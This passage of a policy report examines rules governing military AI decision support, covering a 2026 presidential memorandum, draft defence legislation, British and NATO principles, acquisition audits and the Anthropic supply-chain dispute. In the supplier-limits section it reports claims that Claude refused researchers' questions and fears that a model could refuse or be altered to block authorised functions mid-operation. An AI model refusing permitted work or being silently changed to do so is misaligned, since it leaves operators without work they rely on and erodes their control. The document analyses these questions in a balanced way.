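American doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The only edition now public dates from 2018, so outside lawyers cannot check officers' actions against the current edition. The current edition adds material on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of that material came from the war with Iran, and doctrine usually takes a long time to revise.

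### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review of the directive. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate*, published that week, treated the update as still to come, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

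A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A quick revision may be reasonable because the January 2023 directive predates nearly all military use of language models, but it could remove a test before anyone has designed a better one.

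Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for decision support. It orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, with requirements for implementation and reporting. That policy could cover Maven. The memorandum also requires a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI, both within 120 days.

The new policy revokes National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework under the memorandum had prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for the estimates. This was one of the few American rules written specifically for a decision-support function. The military's general procedures for collateral damage estimates still apply, and the new policy or its classified annex may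 restore the testing and oversight requirements for AI.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but that clause concerns civil liberties, privacy and free speech, and doesn't establish who answers for a building wrongly nominated as a target. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command and not with external regulators. The person who answers for a strike therefore also has the power to stop it, but the chain of command investigates itself.

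### What Congress has passed and proposed

Section 1533 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy, requires the Pentagon to form a cross-office team to assess and oversee AI models. A common assessment framework is due in 2027. Because the section covers models rather than weapons, it can apply to decision support. A commander would still learn little from the assessment about any one target nomination, since a model that passes can work from an outdated database entry.

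The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 10 June, during a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the reviews under Directive 3000.09 into law and keep its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition. To make the phrase more specific, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

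Those records would be the most useful part for decision support. With them, Central Command could have said whether Maven contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident inquiries leave out near misses, so a good repository could begin to show how often checks work. Its findings would depend heavily on what the Pentagon counts as a system failure. If a stale record passes through working software, one unit might log a near miss and another an ordinary clerical correction.

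The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. A model could therefore still help choose the targets in a plan that a president has minutes to accept or reject.

The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

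The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the 2027 act, and that Democrats were due to take over both chambers in the next Congress. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to be settled together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators could still drop any of the committee's AI provisions.

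### Britain, NATO and international talks

British rules apply to decision support more readily than Directive 3000.09 does because they cover military AI in general. The Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles in 2022, including clear human responsibility for what AI systems do. Its 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint responsible-AI senior officers, the closest official equivalent to CSET's proposal. Because these officers work well above the analysts who use the software, they are well placed to question a project at the start but less likely to notice that analysts on a night shift have stopped checking sources.

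NATO agreed on six principles for the use of AI in 2021, including traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Member states apply these principles through national rules, so officers from different countries who use the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025 may have different duties to check the same output.

Since 2023, governments have discussed non-binding standards at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that covers decision support as well as weapons, but China did not. At the 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it.

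The UN General Assembly opened a discussion of military AI in December 2024, and the ICRC wrote its 2025 submission in response. The older UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so they leave out most decision support. Neither process gives an outside body the right to inspect how a headquarters uses its software.

### What auditors and researchers have examined

Armed forces can require human checks in the contracts under which they buy systems. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They followed a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical ordinary software programme through the planning phase, and assessed whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for AI-specific needs at each point where officials have to write a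 document or make a decision.

The pathway consistently covered cybersecurity and building software in modules. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and managing declining performance. Controls for human oversight exist, but they are scattered across supplementary documents rather than built into the plans that programme offices must produce. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that staff may need to consult. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020.

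A programme office could therefore complete the core paperwork for a targeting system without deciding who must check the system's nominations or what source to check them against. The study applied the rules to an imaginary programme, so it can't show how often this happens. A conscientious office may follow every supplementary document. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI-specific branch to the pathway and changing the existing planning documents, which would make the outcome depend less on how conscientious an office is.

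A newer Pentagon instruction took effect on 8 September. It calls for using the same pathway, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, so any weaknesses in the pathway's guidance will affect more programmes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction's rules for programmers who use AI. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software. A similar rule for strikes would require staff to record which model helped nominate each target.

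In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm measures, which overlap with decision support because civilian-harm staff had worked on updating no-strike lists. An audit of such a programme can establish whether posts exist and are filled. To find out whether the staff see a target in time to object, an auditor would have to follow individual targets through the approval process.

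### Whether a supplier may set limits on use

A supplier's terms of use, which are set outside the chain of command, can also restrict what an armed force does with a model. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

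The Pentagon argues that troops can't depend on software that might refuse to work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority of a federal appeals court accepted this concern, saying that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government also had evidence that Anthropic objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the Pentagon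 considered authorised. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The argument about reliability has some weight because a developer often knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company also contends that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

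The courts have ruled differently under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. These rulings concern purchasing law and free speech, so they don't settle which military uses of AI are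 safe.

Separating limits in a contract from limits in the software would help. A headquarters that knows a contract forbids some use can buy another tool for it before a war begins. But a refusal built into the model, or an update the supplier makes without notice, may come as a surprise in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's concern about failed operations is strongest for these surprises.

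The presidential memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modifications would also help with recertification, because a unit would know when its model had changed. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to one year. Nguyen and Horowitz describe this directive as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use, so it may discourage contract terms that set such limits as well as hidden refusals.

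The outcome may matter less for decision support than the publicity suggests. Claude reportedly ranked targets for the campaign against Iran while Anthropic was insisting on both restrictions, and this use complied with them as long as people approved the strikes. A supplier that wanted to make target nomination safer would need different terms, such as a minimum review or a second source. It would also struggle to enforce those terms on a classified network, where it may not see how staff use the model.

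### Written rules and wartime practice

Outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone follows the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the directive's review process for any particular weapon. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a review could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. The Pentagon could still publish how many systems it reviewed and how many it rejected or sent back, which would reveal little about any one of them.

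Vague wording makes compliance easy to claim. Even a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a target arguably exercises human judgement. A rule that required a dated image and one source the software hadn't used would be easier to audit, because breaches would be clearer. It would also be harder to follow in an emergency, which helps explain why official texts use words like "appropriate".

Rules also need enough people to carry them out. Central Command's civilian-harm team reportedly shrank from ten people to one before the war with Iran, although the duty to take precautions had not changed. A responsible-AI officer who also runs the unit's computers and plans its exercises would probably have too little time to apply the safeguards.

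A procedure may fail to prevent a mistake even when staff follow it. According to CNN, a rule in the Iran campaign required staff to refer sites with old intelligence to senior officers, who approved such sites anyway. The rule determined who made the decision but apparently did not require that person to obtain new evidence.

Most official rules allow exceptions, and war gives armed forces many occasions to use them. Directive 3000.09 permits a waiver for urgent military need, and doctrine lets commanders depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Armed forces could at least count these exceptions. If officers approved 490 of 500 sites flagged as possibly civilian, either the flags were nearly always mistaken or the officers had stopped checking. Inspectors could re-examine a random sample of 50 approved sites. Even if all 50 proved to be military, as many as 27 of the 490 could still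 plausibly be civilian, so the inspectors would need a larger sample before calling the procedure safe.
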